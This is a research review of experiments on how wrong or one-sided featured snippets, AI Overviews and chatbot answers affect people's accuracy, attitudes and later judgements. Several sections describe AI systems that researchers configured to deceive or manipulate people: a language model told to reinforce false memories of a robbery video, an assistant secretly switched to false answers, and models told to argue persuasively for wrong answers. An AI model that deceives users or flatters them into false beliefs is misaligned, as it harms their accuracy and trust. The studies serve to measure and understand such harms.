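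The team's explanation for the disappointing result is that coaching took time away from searching. Pre-tests had suggested that the whole study would take seven minutes, and people spent about three minutes talking to the chatbot. Almost all of them did this before they searched, and fewer than half went on to open a result. They may have learned how to check a source without then checking one. The chatbot may also have tired or annoyed them. The trial had no group that used the chatbot without seeing an overview, so it could not measure the effect of the coaching by itself.

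People who had longer conversations were somewhat more likely to be right. The discussion section presents this as evidence that sustained engagement improves performance, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). People who persist with a chatbot may also be more careful searchers.

### How the overview compares with the snippet

The two experiments share three questions and two researchers, which makes them easier to compare than most.

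| | Featured snippet, 2022 | AI Overview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96, each seeing four pages | 261, each seeing one type of page |
| Ordinary results | Fixed, evenly split | Live, leaning towards yes |
| Could people open results? | No | Yes |
| Answer recorded before the search? | Yes | No |
| Correct with ordinary results only | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Correct with a wrong answer on top | 32.3% | 43.2% |
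| Estimated effect of the wrong answer | 26 points lower (11 to 41) | 23 points lower (8 to 37) |

The snippet estimate is smaller than the 33-point gap in final scores because it adjusts for the answers people gave beforehand. The intervals for the two formats overlap almost completely, so neither format is clearly more misleading. A true difference of 10 points in either direction would easily fit the data.

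Participants in the 2026 trial could rewrite the query and read whole pages, and their accuracy still fell by a similar amount. This addresses the objection that participants in the older trial could not look any further. The newer trial is weaker in that it has no answers from before the search, so it cannot show who changed their mind, or whether the overview mostly swayed people who were unsure.

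The stakes were low in both studies. Participants in the overview trial got £1 whether or not they answered correctly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that people asked for AI advice less and answered more accurately when they were rewarded for accuracy.

A direct comparison would show the same false text to some people in a snippet and to others in an overview. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) came close, with 4,927 participants. One group saw AI-written answers laid out like a featured snippet, with a statement that AI had not written them, while another saw AI-written answers labelled as AI-written. However, the study examined trust, and people can trust a source without adopting its answer.

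### Other experiments with wrong AI answers

Few other researchers have put a wrong AI summary above a list of results and then checked people's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice, and none has quite this design. The list omits the Bink trial, though, so it may have missed others. Yiwei Xu and colleagues (2025) used mock results pages in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, but for questions with no correct answer.

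The closest experiments give people a chatbot or an AI search tool along with access to the web. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each page showed a chatbot's answer by default, and the answer was wrong for half of the questions. People could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some checked every answer, others checked none, and overreliance on the chatbot persisted. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This is another reason to be careful with the 22-point gap between people who opened results and people who didn't.

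Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, which is closer in subject to the overview trial. Participants could consult other sources as well as an AI system. Searching the web made them more accurate and less likely to agree blindly with the AI, but overall they still did worse than people who had no AI.

*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) came closer to the layout of a results page. It showed 560 people AI answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. The answers appeared alone, beside search results or with a live search. But the participants had to evaluate the answers, which puts people more on guard than an ordinary search does.

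The effect extends beyond search. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly replaced with a deceptive one in the last round. Accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where people had not watched the relevant part of the video. Like the people who opened no results, these participants had chosen not to look, so we can't tell from this figure how much watching would have protected them.

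## Do prominent answers also change opinions on questions with no single right answer?

In three experiments on debated questions, people's opinions moved towards whichever side the prominent answer took, by a modest amount on average. The change behind the most alarming published figure, a 38.6% shift in votes, was smaller than it sounds.

### What takes the place of a wrong answer

A Cochrane review can't settle whether pupils should wear uniforms. Two people can agree on every fact about cost, discipline and comfort and still disagree about uniforms because they weigh those things differently. A snippet that favours uniforms therefore isn't wrong in the way that a snippet recommending a useless treatment is, and neither is a reader who comes to agree with it, so researchers can't measure accuracy or overreliance on this kind of question.

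A change of opinion after a search isn't a bad sign, because people search partly to find arguments they hadn't thought of, and a good argument should persuade them.

One way to test whether the answer box has undue influence is to ask whether readers would have reached a different view if it had taken the other side and the rest of the page had stayed the same. If so, the software's choice of passage has partly determined an opinion that should rest on the arguments. The influence is even harder to defend when the box adds nothing to what is already on the page, or when readers don't notice that it gives only one side.

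### Snippets for and against school uniforms

Two of the researchers behind the health experiment on snippets also ran the first of the three studies, *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 256 people and kept the 182 who had a neutral or mild view on at least one of three claims: that students should have to wear uniforms, that intellectual property rights should exist, and that obesity is a disease.

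Each person saw a page about one claim, with a snippet and nine ordinary results, and could open any of them. Five of the ten items supported the claim and five opposed it. Each claim had four versions of the page, two with a supporting snippet and two with an opposing one. The same four passages filled the top four places in every version, and the team changed only which of them came first and appeared in the snippet box.

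This design separates the effect of the box from the effect of its text better than the health experiment did. Everyone who got the same claim was shown the same four passages, so the difference between groups should come mainly from prominence. The design still combines the effect of the box with the effect of being first.

On a scale from −3 to 3, attitudes rose by an average of 0.55 points after a snippet in favour and fell by an average of 0.28 after a snippet against. The difference is 0.83 points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 1.2), or 0.70 standard deviations (*d* = 0.70).

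No group saw a page without a snippet, so the study can't show how ordinary results alone would have affected opinions. Snippets in favour seem to have shifted opinions twice as much as snippets against, but the rest of the page may have pushed everyone towards yes. If both kinds of snippet were equally persuasive, the rest of the page raised scores by about 0.14 points and each snippet moved them about 0.42 points in its own direction.

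The paper reports that only 14% of people who leaned one way and saw a snippet favoring the other side changed sides to match it. The true share may be higher. Other percentages in the same passage are shares of all 121 people who started with a slight lean, and 17 out of 121 is also 14%. If the 14% was calculated this way, 17 people changed sides out of perhaps 60 who saw an opposing snippet, which is nearly 30%. Even that is well below the health experiment, where at least half of the people whom a snippet contradicted switched answers. However, participants in the health experiment had only two answers to choose from, while participants in this one could move by a single point and stay on the same side.

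### Did people borrow the snippet's arguments?

Bink and colleagues also examined whether people adopted the snippet's reasons. Participants explained their view before searching and added any new arguments afterwards. The researchers sorted arguments into seven types, including moral arguments about fairness, economic arguments about profit or value, and functional arguments about what works.

This analysis covered 99 people who had not used the snippet's type of argument before searching. Afterwards, 32 of them (32%) used it, clearly more than the one in seven (14%) expected by chance.

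One in seven would be the right benchmark if everyone gave one argument and all seven types were equally likely. But some people give no argument and can't match the snippet, while others give two and have two chances to match it. Some types also suit a topic better than others, so an argument about school uniforms is more likely to concern fairness than sustainability.

The paper's own numbers raise doubts about the benchmark. The analysis left out 83 of the 182 participants, all of whom had already used the snippet's type of argument, according to the limitations section. If so, 46% of participants matched a snippet they hadn't yet seen. The real share is probably lower, because the team also excluded people who gave no explanation or no clear reason, but it could easily exceed one in seven. The 95% confidence interval around the 32% runs from about 24% to 42%, so a chance rate of one in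 four would make the finding inconclusive.

A better benchmark would be how often people used the same type of argument after seeing a different snippet on the same topic. Other researchers could calculate this from the team's published data.

Participants' written explanations show little sign of mindless copying. One participant had never considered patents on medicines and now thought that companies should have to license them to other producers. Another doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. Among people who spent longer on the task, 38.0% took up the snippet's type of argument, compared with 26.5% of those who spent less time, a difference that could be due to chance. This looks more like persuasion than uncritical adoption. Even so, the passage in the box influenced participants more than the passages just below it, though only 18% of participants opened any result.

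### One-sided AI summaries

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* describes a larger experiment that included the comparison group the snippet study lacked. Yiwei Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 ordinary results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

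Most pages also had a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle of the list. The team had told OpenAI's GPT-4o to write each summary from the results on the page but to stress only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 people saw no summary. Afterwards, everyone rated the practice on scales from 1 to 6, such as harmful to beneficial. They also reported how likely they were to take it up and whether they supported a related policy.

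| Summary | Attitude | Intention | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, at the top | 3.89 | 3.65 | 2.23 |
| Benefits, in the middle | 3.74 | 3.53 | 2.26 |
| None | 3.43 | 3.45 | 2.18 |
| Harms, in the middle | 3.17 | 3.19 | 1.89 |
| Harms, at the top | 2.92 | 3.01 | 1.79 |

Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries raised attitudes by about 0.38 points and the harm summaries lowered them by about 0.40, each a *d* of roughly 0.25. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the benefit group would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

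The 0.70 in the snippet study compares people who saw opposite snippets. The equivalent figure here, for people who saw opposite summaries, is about 0.52, so the two effects are closer than they may look.

The summary's position affected attitudes, but less than its presence did. The gap in attitudes between the benefit and harm groups was 0.97 points with the summary at the top and 0.57 with it in the middle. Anchoring would require the summary to come first, so it explains only part of the effect. In separate tests of the benefit and harm summaries, only the harm summaries shifted attitudes significantly more at the top. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy scores.

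### Weaker effects on intentions and policy

The effects on people's intentions and policy views came almost entirely from the harm summaries, which lowered intention scores by 0.35 points and policy scores by 0.34. The benefit summaries raised them by only 0.15 and 0.06, and neither increase was statistically significant.

The paper still reports that its hypotheses on both outcomes were supported. It tested the benefit and harm summaries jointly, and a joint test can be significant even when only one of them has an effect. The team had preregistered separate comparisons but later switched to the joint test, which they said fitted the hypotheses better.

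The policy result is also hard to reconcile with the scale the paper describes, which runs from strong opposition to strong support. The questions asked about restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. On that scale, people who had read about harms would support restrictions the least, the opposite of what one would expect. The team treats the result as a move towards the summary's side, which makes sense only if they reversed the scores first, and the paper doesn't mention that they did.

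### Who was easier to sway?

Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew less about the topic. They also had more effect on people who trusted AI in general. Among people who read harm summaries, those who trusted AI more showed larger effects on intentions and policy scores, but not on attitudes. Familiarity with the topic made no reliable difference to the effects of harm summaries.

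These patterns are tentative. Yiwei Xu and colleagues ran 24 tests of this kind and described some results with p-values above 0.1 as marginally significant. Six of the 24 were significant at the usual threshold, compared with about one expected by chance. Some of the effects are probably real, but any single finding could be a fluke. Participants also rated their familiarity and their trust in AI after seeing the page, so a summary that impressed them or made them feel well informed could have changed those ratings.

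### Was the influence undue?

When the test switched which side the summary took, people's attitudes depended on that side, even though everyone given the same topic saw the same ordinary results. According to the team, the summaries added no new information because the model had drawn them from the headlines and extracts below.

The summaries did repeat some of that information, however. Someone who saw a harm summary read about the dangers of raw milk twice and about its supposed benefits once. The study had no group with a balanced summary, and none with an ordinary result that repeated the same points, so it can't separate the effect of an AI summary's authority from the effect of repetition. Participants spent an average of 95 to 103 seconds on the page in the summary groups and 86 seconds in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

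Some participants also paid little attention to where the text came from. About 19% answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had included an AI summary. Excluding them did not change the main results.

The four topics involve facts as well as opinions. Whether raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria is a factual question, for example, and the team told participants afterwards if their page had contained false claims. Some attitudes may therefore have moved towards or away from the truth, but the study didn't measure this. Participants also couldn't open any results. They gave their opinions straight after reading, so the effect may have faded within days.

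### Votes for politicians nobody knew

The largest published effects come from a group led by the psychologist Robert Epstein. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked American participants to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, who competed to be prime minister of Australia in 2010. They chose a foreign election so that all participants would be undecided. In the second experiment, participants rated their familiarity with Gillard at 1.7 and with Abbott at 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

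Participants read a short neutral biography of each politician, chose one, and then had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation of Google. In the second experiment, the search results alternated between the two sides. Above the results, 119 of the 177 participants also saw a box that favoured one politician. All participants then chose again. The reported shift towards the politician favoured in the box was 38.6%.

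The boxes were blunt. One began by calling Abbott "the better candidate" and then quoted criticism of Gillard as "clueless". Real snippets can be nearly as direct, and the paper describes one from 2017 that stated Google's own music service was better than Spotify. But someone with no stake in an election has little reason to choose one stranger after just reading that the other is better. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

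The other measures in the experiment show a milder effect. On a scale from −5 to 5, preferences moved towards the favoured politician by 0.89 points, a *d* of 0.26. Participants' ratings of how much they liked and trusted each politician, and of their overall impression, fell for both politicians, though by less for the one in the box. The paper treats these differences as not significant, although two of the three would pass the usual threshold. The box seems to have influenced participants' choice more than their opinions of the two politicians.

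Few participants reported noticing bias, and those who did shifted much less than those who didn't (12.5% against 44.4%). The share who reported noticing it appears as 12.5% in one part of the paper and 19.3% in another. The team asked only whether anything had "bothered" people, so others may have noticed the bias without minding it.

In the first experiment, with 421 people, adding a biased box to search results that already had the same bias raised the shift from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third experiment replaced the results page with an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The reported shift was 43.8% after one answer and 65.8% after six. The team swapped the politicians' names to make opposite versions of each answer, so the assistant told some participants that one man favoured closer ties with the United States and told others that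 his opponent did. Which man favoured closer ties is a factual question, so this experiment partly tested whether people believe false statements.

### What a 38.6% shift means

It doesn't mean that 38.6% of people changed their vote. Epstein's group calls its measure vote manipulation power. Let *x* be the number of people who, before searching, chose the politician that their page would go on to favour, and *y* the number who chose that politician afterwards. The measure is

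(*y* − *x*) / *x*

The 38.6% figure is a percentage increase in the number of supporters, not a change in percentage points. If 50 out of 100 people supported the favoured politician beforehand, a 38.6% increase would bring the number to about 69, meaning about 19 people would have changed sides. Epstein and colleagues make the same conversion in their discussion, but their abstract gives only the 38.6% figure.

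The measure comes from the group's earlier research on the order of ordinary results. In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that people tended to favour a candidate when the pages supporting that candidate came first. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the series, reports that the original work comprised five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and that biased results can shift between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

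Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the method to topics other than elections. Among 246 people who saw biased results about artificial intelligence, the number who chose the view those results favoured rose from 124 to 155, a relative increase of 25% but a gain of less than 13 percentage points. The relative increase was 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

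In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised the measure for adding together shifts towards opposing candidates. In one of the 2015 experiments, results favouring the first candidate raised that candidate's support from 8 to 22 people in a group of 34. In another group, results favouring the second candidate raised that candidate's support from 23 to 24. The measure combines these into an increase from 31 to 46, or 48%, which describes neither group well. A real search engine could favour only one candidate at a time, and the effect would depend heavily on which one.

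In a two-way race that starts level, the measure equals the favoured candidate's winning margin, because each person who changes sides adds one vote to that candidate and takes one from the opponent. For example, a 69 to 31 result is a margin of 38 points. But readers can easily mistake the measure for the share of people who changed their minds, and Zweig used an invented example to show that it can exceed 100% with three candidates.

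The more realistic test, in India, involved 2,150 voters shortly before an election. Vote manipulation power was 10.6%. By Zweig's count, the favoured candidate's net gain was only 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. The often quoted 20% came from leaving out people who had turned against the candidate their page favoured, and the 80% came from a single demographic subgroup. Zweig was writing about reordered results, before the answer-box experiments, but those experiments use the same measure. The Indian result also suggests that an answer box would move far fewer people in an election they knew and cared about.

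### From an experiment to an election

Epstein and colleagues estimate that biased answer boxes could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American presidential election. They start with 150 million voters, assume that 10% are undecided, and apply the shift from their experiment. The estimate holds only if every undecided voter relies on boxes that all favour the same candidate, and responds as the American participants did to two unfamiliar Australian candidates.

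Researchers objected years earlier to a similar estimate by Epstein, who calculated that biased search results might have shifted between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes in 2016. He based this on searches by 95 people, 21 of whom were undecided. Kruzel (2019), in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, quotes Northwestern University professor Nicholas Diakopoulos as saying that the paper didn't explain the calculation well enough for others to judge it. Google denied ever altering results to manipulate political sentiment, and Epstein told Kruzel he had never accused the company of doing so deliberately.

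Some critics still thought the subject deserved study. In the Los Angeles Times article *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), UCLA professor Ramesh Srinivasan questioned how many undecided voters use Google to choose a candidate. But he called the larger issue extremely important.

### The three experiments on a common scale

The headline figures of 0.70, 0.25 and 38.6% are not comparable. A rough way to compare the studies is to take the gap in opinion between people who saw opposite answers in each study and divide it by the length of that study's opinion scale.

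| | Snippets, 2023 | AI summaries, 2025 | Answer boxes, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 182 | 2,004 | 177 |
| Could they open results? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group without a prominent answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gap between opposite answers | 0.83 points | 0.76 points | about 1.8 points |
| Length of the scale | 6 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Gap as a share of the scale | 14% | 15% | 18% |

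The figure for answer boxes comes from doubling the 0.89-point shift, on the assumption that the two groups were similar in size and moved equally far in opposite directions. It covers only the second experiment.

The studies largely agree on this measure, although one used much blunter wording than the others. Each answer moved opinions by an average of 7% to 9% of the scale. A shift that size would rarely turn an opponent into a supporter, but it could determine which side someone near the middle takes, and both the snippet and voting studies deliberately recruited people without firm views.

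### Are real answers this one-sided?

All three teams used answers that took one side, so the harm outside the laboratory depends on how often real answers do the same. Bink and colleagues searched Google for their own three topics and found a one-sided snippet for each. The snippet on school uniforms gave only one side, although the Britannica article it came from gave arguments for and against.

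Model-written summaries may be more balanced than those in the experiment, where the model was instructed to leave out half of the evidence. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI browsers often made slanted news more neutral. In coverage of Israel and the Middle East, for instance, summaries moved 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones towards neutral. Summaries occasionally added slant. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. These browsers summarised news articles, whereas an AI Overview also depends on which pages the system selects, and that selection can slant the answer.

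## Does a wrong answer also reduce accuracy on later tasks?

Experiments on chatbots and diagnostic software suggest that a wrong answer can reduce accuracy on later tasks. In one study, wrong information still affected people a week later, and in others it led to errors on new questions, though the effect was usually smaller than at first. Nobody seems to have tested this with search results.

"Later" can mean three things. Suppose Anna reads a snippet that wrongly says traction helps back pain. She may repeat the wrong answer as soon as she finishes searching, or she may still give it a week later. She may also answer a new question incorrectly, because she applies what she learned about traction to another treatment or because she trusts the next answer box she sees.

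The results-page experiments described so far measured only the answer people gave right after the search. Searches of arXiv and PubMed turned up none that asked the same people again days later. Each participant in the snippet study saw four pages in a row, so a reanalysis of its data could test whether a wrong snippet changed how people responded to the next one.

### The same question a week later

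The closest evidence comes from a simulated witness interview in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The 200 participants watched a security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details. One of these was about where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

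One group got these questions in a written survey and another from a chatbot with a fixed script. The third group talked to a language model that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone accepted the car, the model praised the answer and added more about it. The control group skipped this step. Everyone then answered questions about the video, and again a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted, on average.

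| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Chan and colleagues emphasise that false memories induced by the language model were as common after a week as on the first day. But errors in the control group nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. If each group had about 50 people, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is roughly 7 to 26 points. After a week, the error rates in the survey and scripted chatbot groups were only 8 or 9 points higher than in the control group, which could be due to chance.

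A featured snippet is more like the survey than the language model because it presents its claim once and doesn't praise the reader for agreeing, which suggests a weaker lasting effect. However, these participants could not rewatch the video, while a searcher who forgets the answer can repeat the query and may get the same wrong answer.

### After a correction

A wrong answer can keep influencing people even after they come across the right one. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then says that there is no evidence against the company. Participants still tend to agree that the company dumped the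 chemicals and should take responsibility.

There are two main explanations. People may remember the claim but fail to recall the correction, or they may have built the claim into their understanding of what happened and never fully revised it, since removing it would leave the dead fish unexplained. To compare the two, Hey and colleagues told 435 people whether the claim and the correction came from a trustworthy journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some learned this just before reading each statement and others only afterwards. The source's credibility affected people's final judgements only if they learned about it before reading. This favours the second explanation, because everyone knew who the sources were by the time they gave those judgements.

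Featured snippets show the passage before its source, and this order could matter. Someone who reads the claim before noticing that it comes from a shop may not discount it enough. But the passage and source are very close together, and many readers probably see both at once.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found that text written by AI can also keep influencing readers after it is corrected. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. The article influenced readers' reasoning whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human. A correction reduced this influence, but eliminated it only when readers had also read an explanation of why AI text can be wrong before they read the article.

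### New questions after the AI is gone

A wrong answer might also teach people a false rule that they then apply to new cases. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants saw tissue samples, shown as grids of dark and light cells, and diagnosed each patient by which colour was more common. People working alone made few mistakes.

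Some participants also saw a label, which they thought came from an AI, above each sample. The label was correct for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the second of the three experiments, the labels disappeared after 60 samples, and everyone diagnosed another 25 without them. In the third, one group had the labels for the first 40 samples and the other group had them for the last 40.

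The same researchers repeated the test with new participants in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026). The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the type of sample that the AI got wrong. Its last column gives the error rate of people who had not yet used the AI. The 2026 row leaves out a group that had the AI and read a warning about its errors.

| Experiment | While using the AI | After losing it | People who had not used it |
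|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 6% |

After the AI was removed, roughly half of the extra errors remained in two of the experiments, and most remained in the other. Many people made these errors despite having noticed that the AI was unreliable. In the third experiment of 2023, 80.7% of participants said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice.

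People also repeated the AI's errors on samples they had never seen. Some of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither diagnosis was correct. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI chose the diagnosis that matched its usual mistake 58% of the time, compared with 43% for those who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why people kept making errors without the AI. People may have learned a new rule from it, or they may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to resume. If they only needed time, their errors should have fallen as they worked alone. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly over 40 unaided samples, which fits the first explanation better. The experiments show only that the errors lasted for minutes, because participants continued without the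 AI in the same session. The paper's description of the influence as long term therefore goes beyond its evidence.

This kind of learning requires mistakes that follow a pattern. People can't learn a general rule from one snippet that is wrong about traction and another that is wrong about tooth decay. But if search engines tended to show answers saying that treatments work, people might come to expect this of treatments they had not looked up. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested it.

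### Helpful answers may not improve later accuracy either

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) did test people after a delay, but with a chatbot that gave accurate help. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs paired with false captions. Some used a chatbot that guided them with questions, while others got links, a written explanation or nothing. The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement, but the effect was tiny (*d* = 0.097).

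A week later, everyone judged items without help. The chatbot group had lost its advantage and declined relative to the control group, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India, the decline included claims the chatbot had never discussed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) also concluded that talking to an AI corrected beliefs without building a lasting skill.

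Relying on any AI Overview, even a correct one, might affect later answers. A delayed test of wrong overviews would therefore need a comparison group that sees correct ones, as a test of immediate accuracy does.

### New questions with the same source

People usually return to the same search engine, so a wrong answer might at least make them more careful next time. Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answer after each conversation.

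In the first four conversations, which established the model's track record, a helpful model always argued for the correct answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. At the end, 95% followed a model that had been helpful and 61% followed one that had been wrong four times in a row. In the second experiment, nobody told participants the correct answers, and the track record made no difference. 90% followed the helpful model and 89% followed the unhelpful one. These figures are high partly because the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about.

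The third experiment was a harder test because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly and felt most confident about, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose who got feedback. Instead of a conversation, they gave half of the 420 participants a static hint, a single message that named an answer as correct without giving reasons. The table shows the share of participants who gave up their correct answer.

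| Type of advice | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

According to the abstract, people given feedback learned to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, "67% vs 21% of the time". The 67% refers to people who had the right answer but abandoned it because of a model with a good record, so it doesn't show them following good advice.

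Without feedback, four wrong answers did not noticeably reduce a model's influence. The unhelpful model persuaded 48% of people and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Figures from Jones and colleagues suggest that trust in AI can grow, although the researchers conclude that it starts high and is lost rather than gained. When the model had a good record, it misled 67% of people who had seen its answers confirmed and 38% of those who had not. By a rough calculation, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, about 74% of people followed a language model that had no track record yet, compared with 90% after it had been right four times. Human advisers in the same experiment did not benefit significantly from a good record.

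### What carries over to a search box

A featured snippet falls between the hint and the conversation. It can give reasons and a source, which the hint did not, but readers can't argue with it.

People were about as likely to follow a false hint as a true one. In the first four rounds without feedback, 32% of people who disagreed with a false hint switched to it, compared with 25% for a true hint. Correct and incorrect snippets also changed people's minds at similar rates in the snippet study. But in conversations, true answers did much better than false ones (81% against 48%), perhaps because people could question the model and expose weak arguments.

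The low percentages for hints don't reliably show how many searchers would follow an answer box that is wrong. Participants started out 95% confident on average, but people tend to search for things they are unsure about, and less confident participants were easier to persuade in all four experiments.

The conversation figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary search. The researchers had told the models to argue as persuasively as they could, even for false answers, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Participants also completed all five rounds in one session, and months of using the same search engine could affect people differently.

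### A good assistant that turns bad

Search engines are more likely to be mostly right and sometimes wrong than wrong every time. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* comes closer to this pattern. Its 917 participants answered three rounds of three questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. They could watch short clips containing the answers, and two of the three groups could also ask an AI assistant. For one of those two groups, the researchers had the assistant give false but plausible answers in the third round without telling the participants.

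In that round, people who had the deceptive assistant and had not watched the relevant part were right roughly 20% of the time, about 30 points below people who had not watched it and had no assistant. Among people who had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points, though those who chose to watch may also have been more careful.

Having an assistant also made people less likely to watch the relevant part of a video before answering. The control group answered about a quarter of questions without seeing it. By the third round, the group with the deceptive assistant did so for 45% of questions about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones. People with an assistant watched less and relied on it more over the three rounds, so many had nothing to compare its answers with when it began to deceive them.

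A few people seem to have become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 15.7% of answers when the assistant was deceptive, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. With longer videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. But confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, and people who relied on the deceptive assistant were nearly as sure of their answers as everyone else.

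The study can't show that the two good rounds caused people to trust the assistant in the third, because no group had a deceptive assistant from the start. People might have believed it just as readily in the first round.

### Why ordinary searching gives little feedback

People sometimes do learn quickly that an answer was wrong, and they know where they got it. For example, someone who gets the wrong opening hours finds the shop closed, and someone who gets the wrong instructions for a router still has no internet.

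Feedback on many other questions comes late or never. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing errors. The results of financial or dietary advice can take a long time to appear, and other causes may explain them. Some historical and political questions are never settled.

It can be hard to learn from experience whether the four treatments in the snippet study work. Back pain often eases on its own, so a person who tries traction may credit it with the recovery. Jet lag also passes with or without melatonin. The benefit of dental sealants takes years to appear, and a child who gets no cavities might not have had any without them. Even if antioxidants help with subfertility as much as the newer Cochrane review estimates, no couple could detect the difference from their own case.

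People's private doubts about advice may not replace feedback. In the second of the four experiments on advice, participants who never learned the correct answers still rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one, but they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer on one question but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

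More feedback might not solve the problem for a search engine that is usually right, because it would mostly confirm the engine's answers and give people good reason to trust it more. In the third experiment, the people most likely to abandon a correct answer were those who had just seen the model proved right four times.

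## Do people check a prominent answer before they accept it?

Most people move on from a search without opening a source. In American browsing records from March 2025, people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to search results pages that had one. A later experiment showed that overviews also make people less likely to open other links. But clicks are a rough measure of checking, because people can evaluate an answer without opening a page, and opening a page doesn't mean they evaluated the answer.

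### A month of browsing in the United States

The 1% figure comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had installed tracking software on their devices. The panel's organisers recruit by postal address, which makes the panel more representative than a group of online volunteers. In March 2025, these people visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and the team recorded what they did next. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

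| Next action | Pages without an overview | Pages with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 15% | 8% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | – | 1% |
| Ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |

After about two thirds of visits to either kind of page, people searched Google again or went to a site that the page had not linked to. Some of those searches may have been checks on the answer. For example, someone might read an overview about traction and then search for "traction Cochrane review", but this appears in the data only as another search.

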